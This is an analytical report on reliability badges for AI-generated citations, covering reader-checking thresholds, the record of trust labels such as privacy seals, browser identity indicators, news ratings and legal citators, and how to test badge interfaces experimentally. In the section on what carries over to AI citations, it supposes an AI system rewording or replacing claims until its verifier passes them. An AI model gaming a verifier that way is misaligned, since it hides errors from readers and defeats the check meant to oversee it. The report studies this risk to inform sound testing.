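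A less capable verifier lowers the threshold. With the same reading habits and a false-pass rate of 90%, roughly that of a simple search for matching numbers, the threshold would be 12.5%. Badges from such a tool would leave even a reader who used to check one citation in seven worse off. With a false-pass rate of 5%, the threshold would be 76%.

The assumption that readers check 80% of flagged citations is generous, but for most people the conclusion holds at much lower rates. Someone who used to check 10% of all citations and now checks 5% of the passed ones needs to check 13% of the flagged ones to catch as many errors as before. Someone who used to check 25% needs to check 36% of the flagged ones.

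The result depends more on who responds to the badges. Suppose that, before the badges, nine of ten readers opened no links and the tenth opened all of them, and together they caught 90 errors across their ten copies of the list. If all ten adopt the habits in the example, they will catch about 480. If only the tenth does, and so opens fewer links, the total falls to 48. Badges can reduce checking overall if they reassure careful readers without persuading anyone else to start. The experiment with coloured underlines comes closest to testing this, and it was inconclusive.

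### Duller checks, obeyed flags and costly errors

A badge may also make the checks themselves less effective. The breast-screening readers found fewer cancers even though they looked at every mammogram in both rounds. Suppose someone still opens all 1,000 links, but a tick lowers their chance of recognising an unsupported citation by the same proportion, from 90% to about 49%. They would catch about 75 errors instead of 90, and counting opened links would not reveal the drop.

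The experiment with Theta suggests that 90% is also an optimistic estimate of how often readers recognise an unsupported citation when they open it. If they recognised 40%, with or without badges, the number caught in the example would fall from 48 to 21. The threshold would stay at 53%, because readers without badges would be just as likely to overlook the errors.

Some readers will reject every flagged citation without opening the source. With 91 citations flagged, such a reader avoids 64 errors, compared with 48 for a reader who checks, but also rejects 27 good citations. If the verifier flagged 10% of the good citations, that loss would rise to 90. Counting only avoided errors makes rejecting without checking look better than checking, which is a reason to count rejected good citations as well.

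The calculation assumes that every citation has a badge. If some don't, the lack of a warning can make those citations seem more credible, as research on news labels has found.

Readers may also struggle with the same citations as the verifier. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who saw only the claims were right about 61% of those that ChatGPT judged correctly and 49% of those it got wrong. Suppose that readers recognise 90% of the errors that the verifier flags but only 45% of those it passes. A reader who checked everything would then catch 74 errors instead of 90, so a false pass is less likely to hide an error that the reader would have caught. The threshold rises from 53% to about 64%.

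The threshold can also move the other way if some errors do more harm than others. An invented source is easy for a verifier to detect, and may be more embarrassing than dangerous if the claim happens to be true. A subtle mismatch between a claim and a real source is harder to detect and could do more harm. If each error the verifier passed were five times as harmful as each one it flagged, readers who would otherwise check more than about 25% of citations would prevent less harm with badges than without them. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI citations.

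## What happened when websites, news sources and court cases were given trust labels?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, so they can't show what happens after people have seen a label thousands of times, or after companies have learned how to get one. Trust labels on websites, news and court decisions have a longer record.

| Label | Who assigns it | What it certifies | What people may take it to mean |
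|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe privacy seal | A certification company, paid by the website | The site discloses how it uses personal data and accepts complaints | The site is honest |
| Browser padlock | The browser, using a certificate | The connection is encrypted and the certificate's owner controls the web address | The site is genuine |
| Company name in the address bar | The browser, after a certificate company checks the owner's legal identity | A particular legal entity owns the site | Very little, because few people notice it |
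| NewsGuard shield | Journalists | The publisher meets enough of nine standards | Each story is accurate |
| "False" tag on a headline | Fact-checkers | The headline is false | Headlines without a tag have passed a check |
| Citator signal on a court decision | Mostly legal publishers' editors | How later courts treated the decision | A decision without a red signal is safe to cite |

### Privacy seals

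In the late 1990s, websites began displaying privacy seals, often on their registration and checkout pages. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on each site's description of its own practices.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites with and without seals. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, and Edelman sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The difference remained statistically significant among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

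Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the people or companies most eager for a certificate are the ones who least deserve it. A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones had a TRUSTe seal. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

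Lax enforcement made TRUSTe's seal easy to keep. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it did not require any member to make changes in response to the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards. It earned a fee only when it certified a site.

If visitors had noticed, the seal should have lost its value to the sites that paid for it. Edelman suggests that people learn slowly, so the good reputation of the first members protected the worse ones that followed. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These lists seem to include less popular sites, which would explain why the last figure is below 5.4%. The trend is uncertain because Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour.

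TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when they first circulated, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both accounts could be true, because TRUSTe's rules hardly covered what SiteAdvisor measured. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share visitors' email addresses, and a test address given to the site received 485 messages a week. In such a case, a seal about disclosure could be accurate but still mislead anyone who took it as a sign of good conduct.

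A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required membership of a local business bureau and a more detailed evaluation. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1.0%) failed, but that is too few to establish that the seal was a sign of a trustworthy site. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate linked BBBOnLine's seal to less trustworthy sites, but this result wasn't statistically significant either. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it issued only 631 certificates before closing the programme to new applicants.

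### Padlocks and company names in browsers

A padlock in a browser's address bar used to mean that the connection was encrypted and that the certificate's owner controlled the web address. A fraudster could cheaply get a certificate for a fake shop. A company could pay more and go through a longer check to get an extended-validation certificate, and browsers would then show its legal name beside the address. Even the longer check did not establish whether the company was honest.

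*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether showing the company name from a site's extended validation certificate affected what people did. The researchers, all at Google, hid the name from a random 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browser installations. On sites with these certificates, people submitted forms at almost the same rate with the name (43.45% of page visits) as without it (43.49%). They were also about as willing to let the browser fill in their credit card details.

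People opened the panel behind the name on 0.25% of page loads when the name was visible, compared with 0.02% when it was hidden. They seldom did anything in the panel, so many of these clicks may have been accidents caused by the larger click target. As with the hovers on coloured underlines, more interaction with a label did not necessarily mean more checking. The only sign that hiding the name made people more cautious was a drop in visits to one of the 20 most popular sites, from 18.6 to 14.3 per user, but that measure did not account for how much each person browsed.

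Every site in the test was genuine, so users who carried on as usual weren't harmed. The test imitates an attack by a perfect copy of a familiar site, where the missing name would be the only clue. The test can't show whether people had grown used to the name and stopped noticing it, or had never noticed it.

In a related survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. In some versions, the company's name appeared with the wrong country code, such as Russia's. No more than 8% of those who explained their answers mentioned the code, and it had no measurable effect on how comfortable people felt about logging in. Between 16% and 35%, depending on the version, said they felt comfortable because of the padlock or another sign of an encrypted connection, so they treated a fact about the connection as evidence about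 the site. The Register (2019) reported a similar result from Google's research, in which 85% of people saw nothing strange about a suspicious Google login page.

In August 2019, O'Brien announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that Chrome would move the company name into the panel behind the padlock. Apple had made a similar change to Safari in 2018, according to Chromium, the project Chrome is based on.

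Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people, such as a full-page alert, rather than small reassuring symbols. This gives only limited support for using warning flags instead of ticks, because an amber triangle beside a sentence does not interrupt readers.

### Ratings of news publishers

NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine standards, such as correcting errors and disclosing who owns the site. Its browser extension puts a green shield beside links to sites that score at least 60 and a red one beside links to those that score lower. A green shield therefore reflects the publisher's usual practices, not the linked story.

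For *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues asked a random group of US adults to install the extension for three to four weeks in 2020. They surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing records for 968. In the treatment group, 95% passed the first installation check and 80% passed a second one near the end.

The shields had no detectable effect on how much unreliable news people read, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed false statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects. However, 94% of those who installed the extension felt neutral or positive about it, so users' opinions would have been a poor guide to whether the shields worked.

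Most participants had little to gain from the labels, because more than 65% had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the study. Many would also rarely have seen a shield in Google's results, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on those pages.

Among the 10% of participants who read the least reliable sites, the extension raised the average score of the sites they visited by 5.4%. After the free trial ended and the colours no longer showed a site's rating, the increase was 8.6%. Aslett and colleagues think these people may have learned which sites to avoid. But the group contained fewer than 100 people, and the researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be repeated.

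Labels may also fail because readers overlook them. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two online experiments in which labels on news stories attracted little attention and did not change how credible people found the stories. People remembered a label better when it explained what type of story it marked.

### When only some false headlines have a warning

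Fact-checkers cannot review every story, so a headline without a warning may be true or just unchecked. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers treat a missing warning as a sign of truth. In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw half of the false headlines tagged as disputed by fact-checkers.

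On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines had an average rating of 0.220 without tags. With tags in use, the average was 0.187 for tagged false headlines and 0.229 for untagged ones. The 0.009 increase for untagged headlines was tiny but statistically significant. Of the participants asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

The effect was larger in the second experiment, in which 1,568 people decided whether they would share headlines. A red "FALSE" stamp marked 12 of the 16 false headlines, and participants knew that fact-checkers had reviewed 75% of all the headlines. People were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when there were no stamps. When stamps were used, people were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped false headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

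If both effects stayed the same size, stamps would increase the total sharing of false headlines whenever unstamped false headlines outnumbered stamped ones by more than about two to one, as they almost certainly would on a real social network. But the effect on unstamped headlines would probably be smaller there, because a missing stamp is weaker evidence when fact-checkers have reviewed only a few stories.

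Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a rational reader should make this inference. In their second experiment, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true (80%), compared with half of all the headlines. Readers were right to trust unstamped headlines more, but the four false ones gained trust too. Similarly, when a verifier flags most of the bad citations, readers have good reason to trust the unflagged ones more, which makes the bad citations it missed more convincing.

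Adding a "TRUE" stamp to 12 of the 16 true headlines eliminated the effect. People then knew that an unstamped headline was unchecked, and were slightly less willing to share it than when no headlines were stamped.

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises a 2026 experiment on labels for AI-generated images that found a related problem. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. They also made people doubt true claims illustrated with labeled AI images. Readers used a label about how an image was made to judge whether the claim beside it was true.

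### Signals on court decisions

The closest precedent for badges on AI citations is the legal citator, a service that shows lawyers how later courts have treated a decision. The main American ones are LexisNexis's Shepard's, Westlaw's KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. A red symbol generally means that at least part of a decision may no longer be good law, and a yellow one means that the decision should be used with caution. Lawyers can face professional discipline for relying on an overruled case, so they have a strong reason to check these symbols.

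In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer published the main independent comparison of the three services. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* describes how he started with 73 decisions from a federal appeals court in January 1984 and found 357 instances where at least one citator reported that a later case had treated one of them negatively. He then read the later cases and found that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds.

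All three services labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 instances (15%), according to LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019). Some of the disagreement came from services wrongly labeling treatment as negative. The sample leaves out any negative treatment that all three services missed, so their true miss rates may be higher.

The citators had more trouble interpreting later cases than finding them. The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the decisions in the sample. Each service misdescribed at least one of these, and one service misdescribed three. Some of these mistakes led to wrong labels on other cases. According to LLRX, an advertisement for Shepard's told lawyers to use the service "and be sure".

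Demir and Canbaz (2026) have since tested language models on the same task in *Validate Your Authority*. They gave four models from 2025 the relevant paragraphs from 239 of Hellyer's instances and asked them to classify the treatment. With five broad categories, the best model was right 79.1% of the time, while always answering "limited or distinguished", the most common category, would have scored about 65%. The model correctly identified 21 of the 30 instances in which the earlier decision was no longer valid, but only 5 of the 10 neutral citations that a commercial service had wrongly marked as negative. Newer models may do better, but a working citator would also have to find the relevant paragraphs itself.

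Independent measurements of citators' accuracy are scarce, even though the legal profession depends on their labels. Publishers have produced comparisons, but these tend to favour their own products. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research* argues that KeyCite is most prone to error where a case requires legal judgement. Legaltech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reported that when Filevine, a legal software company, launched a rival citator with AI in September 2026, its product manager still pointed to Hellyer's study as evidence that the established services disagree.

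The services also differ in how much they label. A LexisNexis study of 1,000 cases found that Shepard's displayed a signal on 98.7% of them, while KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag. Lawyers may misread a missing flag much as readers misread untagged headlines. ABA Journal's *Are You Sure You're Relying on the Most Accurate Law?*, an advertisement for KeyCite, warns that many attorneys mistakenly think a case with no red symbol is certified as good law on every point. The advertisement gives no figures and was meant to sell a solution to this problem.

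A signal can also be correct but irrelevant to the point a lawyer is citing the case for. For example, a later court may have rejected the decision's holding on deadlines, when the lawyer is citing its holding on evidence. For this reason, Vanderbilt University Library tells researchers that the only way to know how far they can rely on a negatively treated case is to read the later cases. Under this advice, a signal is a reason to read further, but the advice doesn't cover cases without one.

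### What carries over to AI citations

Website owners choose whether to apply for a seal, which allows the adverse selection Edelman found. Citation badges need not have this problem, because a verifier can check every citation in an answer. The verifier can also recheck a citation with little effort whenever its source changes, whereas BBBOnLine struggled to evaluate a few hundred websites once.

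Selection can return if an AI system rewrites or replaces whatever its verifier flags. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and the verifier passes 30% of unsupported citations and 90% of supported ones. Suppose the system replaces each flagged citation with a new one, which also has a 10% chance of being unsupported, until all 1,000 have a tick. About 36 will be unsupported, down from 100, but readers will see 1,000 identical ticks and no flags to show them which citations to check. The result will be worse if the system learns to reword bad claims until they pass, because the remaining errors will be those the verifier is least able to detect.

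A company that checks its own product's citations has a conflict of interest like TRUSTe's, because a lenient verifier makes the product's answers look better. Competition could encourage stricter checking if independent testers published each product's error rates, but judging by the history of citators, such tests may be rare.

Labelling everything also solves only part of the problem of implied truth, because in practice a verifier will leave some claims unchecked. Readers may assume that claims with no mark passed. If nearly every claim has a tick, they may also overlook a missing tick, much as Chrome's users tended to overlook a missing company name.

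The small effect of NewsGuard's shields is probably weaker evidence about labels on AI citations than about labels on news sites. Most people in that study rarely visited unreliable news sites, whereas most of the AI summaries in the audit of Google contained an apparently unsupported claim. Readers of AI answers would therefore have many more chances to benefit from an accurate flag.

Adding more detail to a label can make it look more dependable than it is. LeeYouk tested a system in which people disclose how they used AI to make or edit the images they post, and software checks each image for signs of AI. Fifteen people filled in disclosure forms for three still images each, using information the researchers supplied. One person selected "audio cleanup" for all three. For an image that came with no original and no record of its creation, nine people attached a source image, and three added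 links to AI chats, all from other tasks. These were probably honest mistakes with an unfamiliar form, but LeeYouk warns that completed disclosures can give an "appearance of transparency" without a coherent account of how an image was made.

The automated check had a similar weakness. In a test on 400 images, it missed 46% of those that AI had made or edited, and 65% of the edited ones. If someone posted a missed image without disclosing the use of AI, the system would display "No AI involvement detected". Yet 12 of the 15 people who viewed posts in the study believed that the system could identify AI content accurately. The researchers had left out AI images that the software failed to detect, so these viewers had little opportunity to learn otherwise.

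## How should an interface with reliability badges be tested?

People can be content with a label that has little effect on what they do, as NewsGuard's users were. A test of reliability badges therefore has to measure which citations readers accept, which ones they check, and how long checking takes.

### What ratings and clicks leave out

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system are only a rough guide to their behaviour. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice, with the reports accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less, so a badge that sends readers to the sources might receive lower ratings.

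*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Clicks are better evidence, but they don't show whether a check worked. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and the researchers looked for the planted errors in the finished work.

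People who relied too much on the chatbot tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole blocks of text. Some of them hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted it anyway. Counting follow-up questions as checking would have included these cases. These are correlations, so they can't show that discouraging pasting would make people more careful.

Scoring speed and satisfaction can even reward the wrong behaviour. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace test in which candidates use an AI assistant. The test records time but does not score it, because a candidate who submits the AI's output unread always finishes first.

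### Counting both kinds of mistake

If researchers know which citations support their claims, they can calculate two basic rates:

over-reliance rate = unsupported citations accepted / all unsupported citations

under-reliance rate = supported citations rejected / all supported citations

These measures describe reliance on the AI answer, so reliance on the verifier needs separate counts. A reader over-relies on the verifier by accepting a false pass or by dropping a sound claim because of a false flag. A reader under-relies on it by overruling a correct badge.

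None of these counts shows whether the badge changed the reader's mind. Someone who accepts a false pass might have accepted the citation without a tick. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide twice, before and after seeing the advice, and use only the cases where the advice contradicts the first decision. Their two measures are

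relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice.

They tested the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, half of which came with wrong AI advice, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change.

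The two measures have to be read together. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 28.1% of the cases where it would have misled them. They rejected most advice and could barely tell good from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of cases where they rejected wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. With explanations, the two figures were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

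Asking readers for a first decision before they see the badge makes them think about every citation, and perhaps open the source, when the badge might have persuaded them not to. The procedure could therefore hide what the test is meant to detect, which is readers relying on badges instead of checking. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. For badges, it would be better to compare separate groups of readers who see the same citations either with or without badges, and to keep the two-step procedure for a smaller side study.

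### Better judgement or more acceptance?

Over-reliance and under-reliance often move in opposite directions, which makes it hard to say whether readers have improved. Signal detection theory separates two factors that affect both rates: sensitivity, which is how well a reader can tell unsupported citations from supported ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the reader needs before rejecting a citation.

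Let H be the share of unsupported citations that readers reject and F the share of supported citations that they reject. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that readers can't tell the two kinds apart. A higher c means that they reject less of everything.

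Suppose readers without badges reject 50% of unsupported citations and 20% of supported ones, and readers with badges reject 31% and 9%.

| | Without badges | With badges |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations rejected | 50% | 31% |
| Supported citations rejected | 20% | 9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 if 10% are unsupported | 230 | 150 |
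| Wrong decisions per 1,000 if 50% are unsupported | 350 | 390 |

The badges made readers more likely to accept citations but no better at telling supported citations from unsupported ones. With badges, readers' accuracy rises from 77% to 85% when one citation in ten is unsupported, but falls from 65% to 61% when half are. A company could therefore make its badges look helpful or harmful by choosing the mix of citations in the test.

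When 10% of citations are unsupported, readers with badges reject 99 fewer sound citations and accept 19 more unsupported ones for every 1,000 citations. They are better off with badges unless accepting an unsupported citation is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar pattern when they shaded the words an AI model was less sure of. Agreement rose from 52% to 57% when the AI was wrong and from 83% to 89% when it was right. By these figures, the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.70, while sensitivity rose only from 0.90 to 1.02, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

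In other recent experiments, people also accepted more AI advice without getting clearly better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2 to 4 percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed the AI was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, this score can rise just because people follow the AI more often.

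Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people in Britain judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw its recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people without AI did, but the two groups did not differ measurably in accuracy or sensitivity. People who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, needed about as much evidence as those without AI. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

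Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to this shift as novices, but their evidence is thin. All the participants were lay people, though some knew more about the task than others. Greater knowledge didn't predict the criterion, but that doesn't show whether the AI shifted it equally for everyone.

Sensitivity can also overstate a reader's own ability when badges are informative. The verifier from the earlier calculation flags 64% of unsupported citations and 3% of supported ones. A reader who obeys every badge without opening any links will have a d′ of 2.24, much higher than in the table, but only because of the verifier. To measure what the reader adds, researchers have to calculate sensitivity separately for ticked and flagged citations. The obedient reader can't distinguish supported from unsupported citations within either group, while a reader who opens the flagged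 links will do well within the flagged group.

A good reader should still demand less evidence to reject a flagged citation than a ticked one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a similar case, a person working with an automated classifier, and finds that the best strategy uses one criterion when the system raises an alert and another when it doesn't. A test should therefore count leniency toward ticked citations as a fault only if it exceeds what the verifier's error rate and the stakes justify.

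### How well could readers have done?

A badge can fail because readers follow it too often, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each failure worsens decisions by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right in every kind of case.

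In an invented example with badges, a reader's own judgement and the verifier's disagree about 100 citations, and exactly one of them is right each time. Half of the disagreements concern plain figures, where the verifier is right 90% of the time. The other half concern summaries of an argument, where it is right 20% of the time.

- Always following the verifier gives 55 right decisions, and always following the reader gives 45. The better of these is the baseline, 55.
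- Following the verifier on figures and the reader on summaries gives 45 + 40 = 85. This is the benchmark.
- Suppose real readers follow the verifier in 70 cases, when the ideal number is 50. The best possible score with 70 is 73, from following it on all 50 figures and 20 of the summaries.
- The real readers follow it on 40 figures and 30 summaries, and get 59 right.

Having both opinions could have added up to 30 right decisions to the baseline (85 − 55). The losses are shares of that possible gain:

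reliance loss = (85 − 73) / 30 = 40%

discrimination loss = (73 − 59) / 30 = 47%.

Readers lost 40% of the gain by following the verifier too often and 47% by following it in the wrong cases. Telling them to trust the badge less would address only the first loss. To reduce the second, the interface would have to show them that the verifier is weak on summaries.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

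The method also exposes poorly designed experiments. In a study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. If a test of badges uses citations that readers can't judge even with the source open, their best strategy is to follow the verifier, and the experiment can't measure whether they check sensibly.

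The benchmark is hard to estimate because every citation is different. If researchers treat each one as its own category, the ideal decision-maker seems to know every answer in advance, which makes real readers look worse than they are. Researchers can instead group similar citations, as in the example. The method also requires the reader's own judgement, which has the same drawback as before.

A simpler score guards against rewarding blind acceptance. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure "error verifiability", or how well an AI's written justification helps someone judge whether its answer is correct. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether people judge it correctly without the justification. They then average people's accuracy across the groups:

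v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄).

If 90% of answers are right, someone who accepts every answer is 90% accurate but scores only 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing. The measure would also work for badges, with supported and unsupported citations in place of right and wrong answers. It also shows whether a badge helps with citations that readers misjudge on their own, or only confirms what they could already see.

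More accurate AI models tended to score worse on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Adding outside information, such as the results of a fact-check, helped, but rewording the justifications or adding suitable expressions of confidence didn't. Most of these ratings came from language models instead of people, so they only suggest how human readers would respond.

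### A design for the experiment

Researchers could randomly assign each reader to one of five versions of an interface. All five would show the same AI answers, with the same mix of supported and unsupported citations, and would include working links to every source.

| Version | What readers see | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No badge | Links only | What readers check and catch unaided |
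| Accurate badge | A correct tick or flag on every citation | The most that the display could achieve |
| Realistic badge | The verdicts of a real verifier, including its errors | The overall effect of the product |
| Random badge | The same numbers of ticks and flags, assigned by chance | How readers react to the badge itself |
| Passages only | The passages the verifier found, without a verdict | Whether the verdict adds anything to the evidence |

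If the test assigns badges at random, some readers will see a tick on a citation and others will see a flag on the same one. Comparing both groups with readers who saw no badge shows how much harm a false pass or a false flag does.

A test with a real verifier is still necessary because its errors aren't random, and readers may struggle with the same citations. If readers accept 80% of the bad citations that the verifier passes, but readers who see no badges accept 75% of them, most of these mistakes are due to the citations themselves.

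Random badges can't stay convincing for long, since anyone who opens a few links will find that they're useless. Researchers could keep the random version short, or add a few random badges to the realistic version so that its badges remain mostly dependable.

The passages-only version matters because it may be a better product. Irons and colleagues compared passages with an AI's check, but that comparison needs repeating with a good verifier and sources that everyone can open.

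#### The task and the payment

Researchers could ask participants to write a short briefing from the AI's answers, as people might do at work. This is a more natural task than judging every citation, which makes readers inspect citations more closely than they otherwise might. Researchers could then count the unsupported claims that participants include and the sound, useful ones they leave out.

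Checking must also cost something, because people with nothing else to do catch an aid's failures easily. If participants have a fixed time and a second paid task, every minute spent on a source has a price. Researchers could pay them to keep down a total loss such as

L = A × (unsupported claims kept) + B × (sound claims dropped) + K × (minutes spent checking),

where A, B and K are costs that participants know in advance. Running the experiment with a low A and a high A would show whether readers check more when errors matter more. It would also prevent a false economy, in which a badge appears to save time only because nobody has counted the errors.

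A test that rewards only caught errors encourages people to suspect everything. Peh and colleagues avoid this by placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and giving people credit for leaving the true statements alone. For the same reason, a test of badges needs citations that look doubtful but are supported, including some that the badges wrongly flag.

#### What to record

The log should show which links readers open, whether they reach the relevant passage, how long they stay there, and what they then do with the claim. If readers judge a citation only by opening it, the share of unsupported citations they catch is

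share opened × share recognised once opened.

A badge can change whether people open a source and how carefully they read it, but the second effect is harder to measure. People choose which links to open, so the ticked sources they open may differ from other ticked sources. Opening a few randomly chosen sources automatically would give a fairer measure of whether a tick affects how carefully people read.

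The records for false flags best distinguish redirection from replacement because they show whether readers opened the source before keeping or dropping the claim.

### When errors are rare

Many experiments, including those by Schemmer, Villavicencio and Palod and their colleagues, make half of the AI's answers wrong. This produces plenty of errors to study, but it also keeps people alert. If 4% of pass badges are wrong, a reader who sees 20 of them has about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of seeing no wrong ones. A reader who opens the links for 5% of pass badges will open one with a wrong badge about once in every 500 badges seen. Most readers in ordinary use will therefore get almost no evidence that pass badges can be wrong.

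Even a perfectly rational reader would behave differently in the two settings. In signal detection theory, someone should reject a citation only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an unsupported citation as from a supported one. In the version of the formula that Peh and colleagues give,

β = (share supported / share unsupported) × (benefit of keeping a sound citation / benefit of rejecting an unsupported one),

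where each benefit includes the cost of the opposite mistake. With equal benefits, β is 1 when half of the ticked citations are unsupported and 24 when 4% are. Readers who reject most false passes in a laboratory may thus accept nearly all of them at home, without having become lazy.

Experiments must be much larger when error rates are realistic. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of false passes that readers reject. If decisions were independent, they would need roughly 385 decisions about false passes in each group. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so researchers need more decisions when each reader makes several. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one reader's decisions, the figure that Villavicencio and colleagues used to plan their experiment.

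| Session | False passes per reader | Readers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ticks, half of them wrong | 10 | 108 |
| 25 ticks, 4% wrong | 1 | 385 |
| 100 ticks, 4% wrong | 4 | 154 |
| 200 ticks, 4% wrong | 8 | 116 |

With five versions, the 25-tick design would need more than 1,900 people. Detecting a fall of 5 percentage points instead of 10 would take about four times as many. Longer sessions reduce the number of readers needed and give complacency time to develop, though they may cause boredom that ordinary readers wouldn't feel. A sensible compromise is to keep errors rare for most of the test and include one group with frequent errors, to see how much the error rate matters.

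Language models acting as readers may help to find confusing displays before researchers recruit people on this scale, but they are poor substitutes for a tired person who has just seen 50 correct ticks. When Peh and colleagues asked an AI to play careless candidates, it still mostly acted carefully. In a study with 19 students, Zhu and colleagues found that models' judgements of justified answers matched people's with a score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They call this high, but it leaves a lot of disagreement.

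### Weeks of ordinary use

Raees and Papangelis say that how people's reliance develops over time remains under-explored. A field trial could give badges to a random half of a product's users for several months and record how often each half opens links. If badges redirect checking, users who see them should open fewer ticked links and more flagged ones, and keep doing so. If badges gradually replace checking, those users will open fewer links of both kinds over time.

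Removing the badges at the end of the test would show whether they have a lasting effect. Users might return to their old habits, or they might keep leaving links unopened even though a verifier no longer checks them. The second outcome would be worse than any harm a one-hour experiment can detect.

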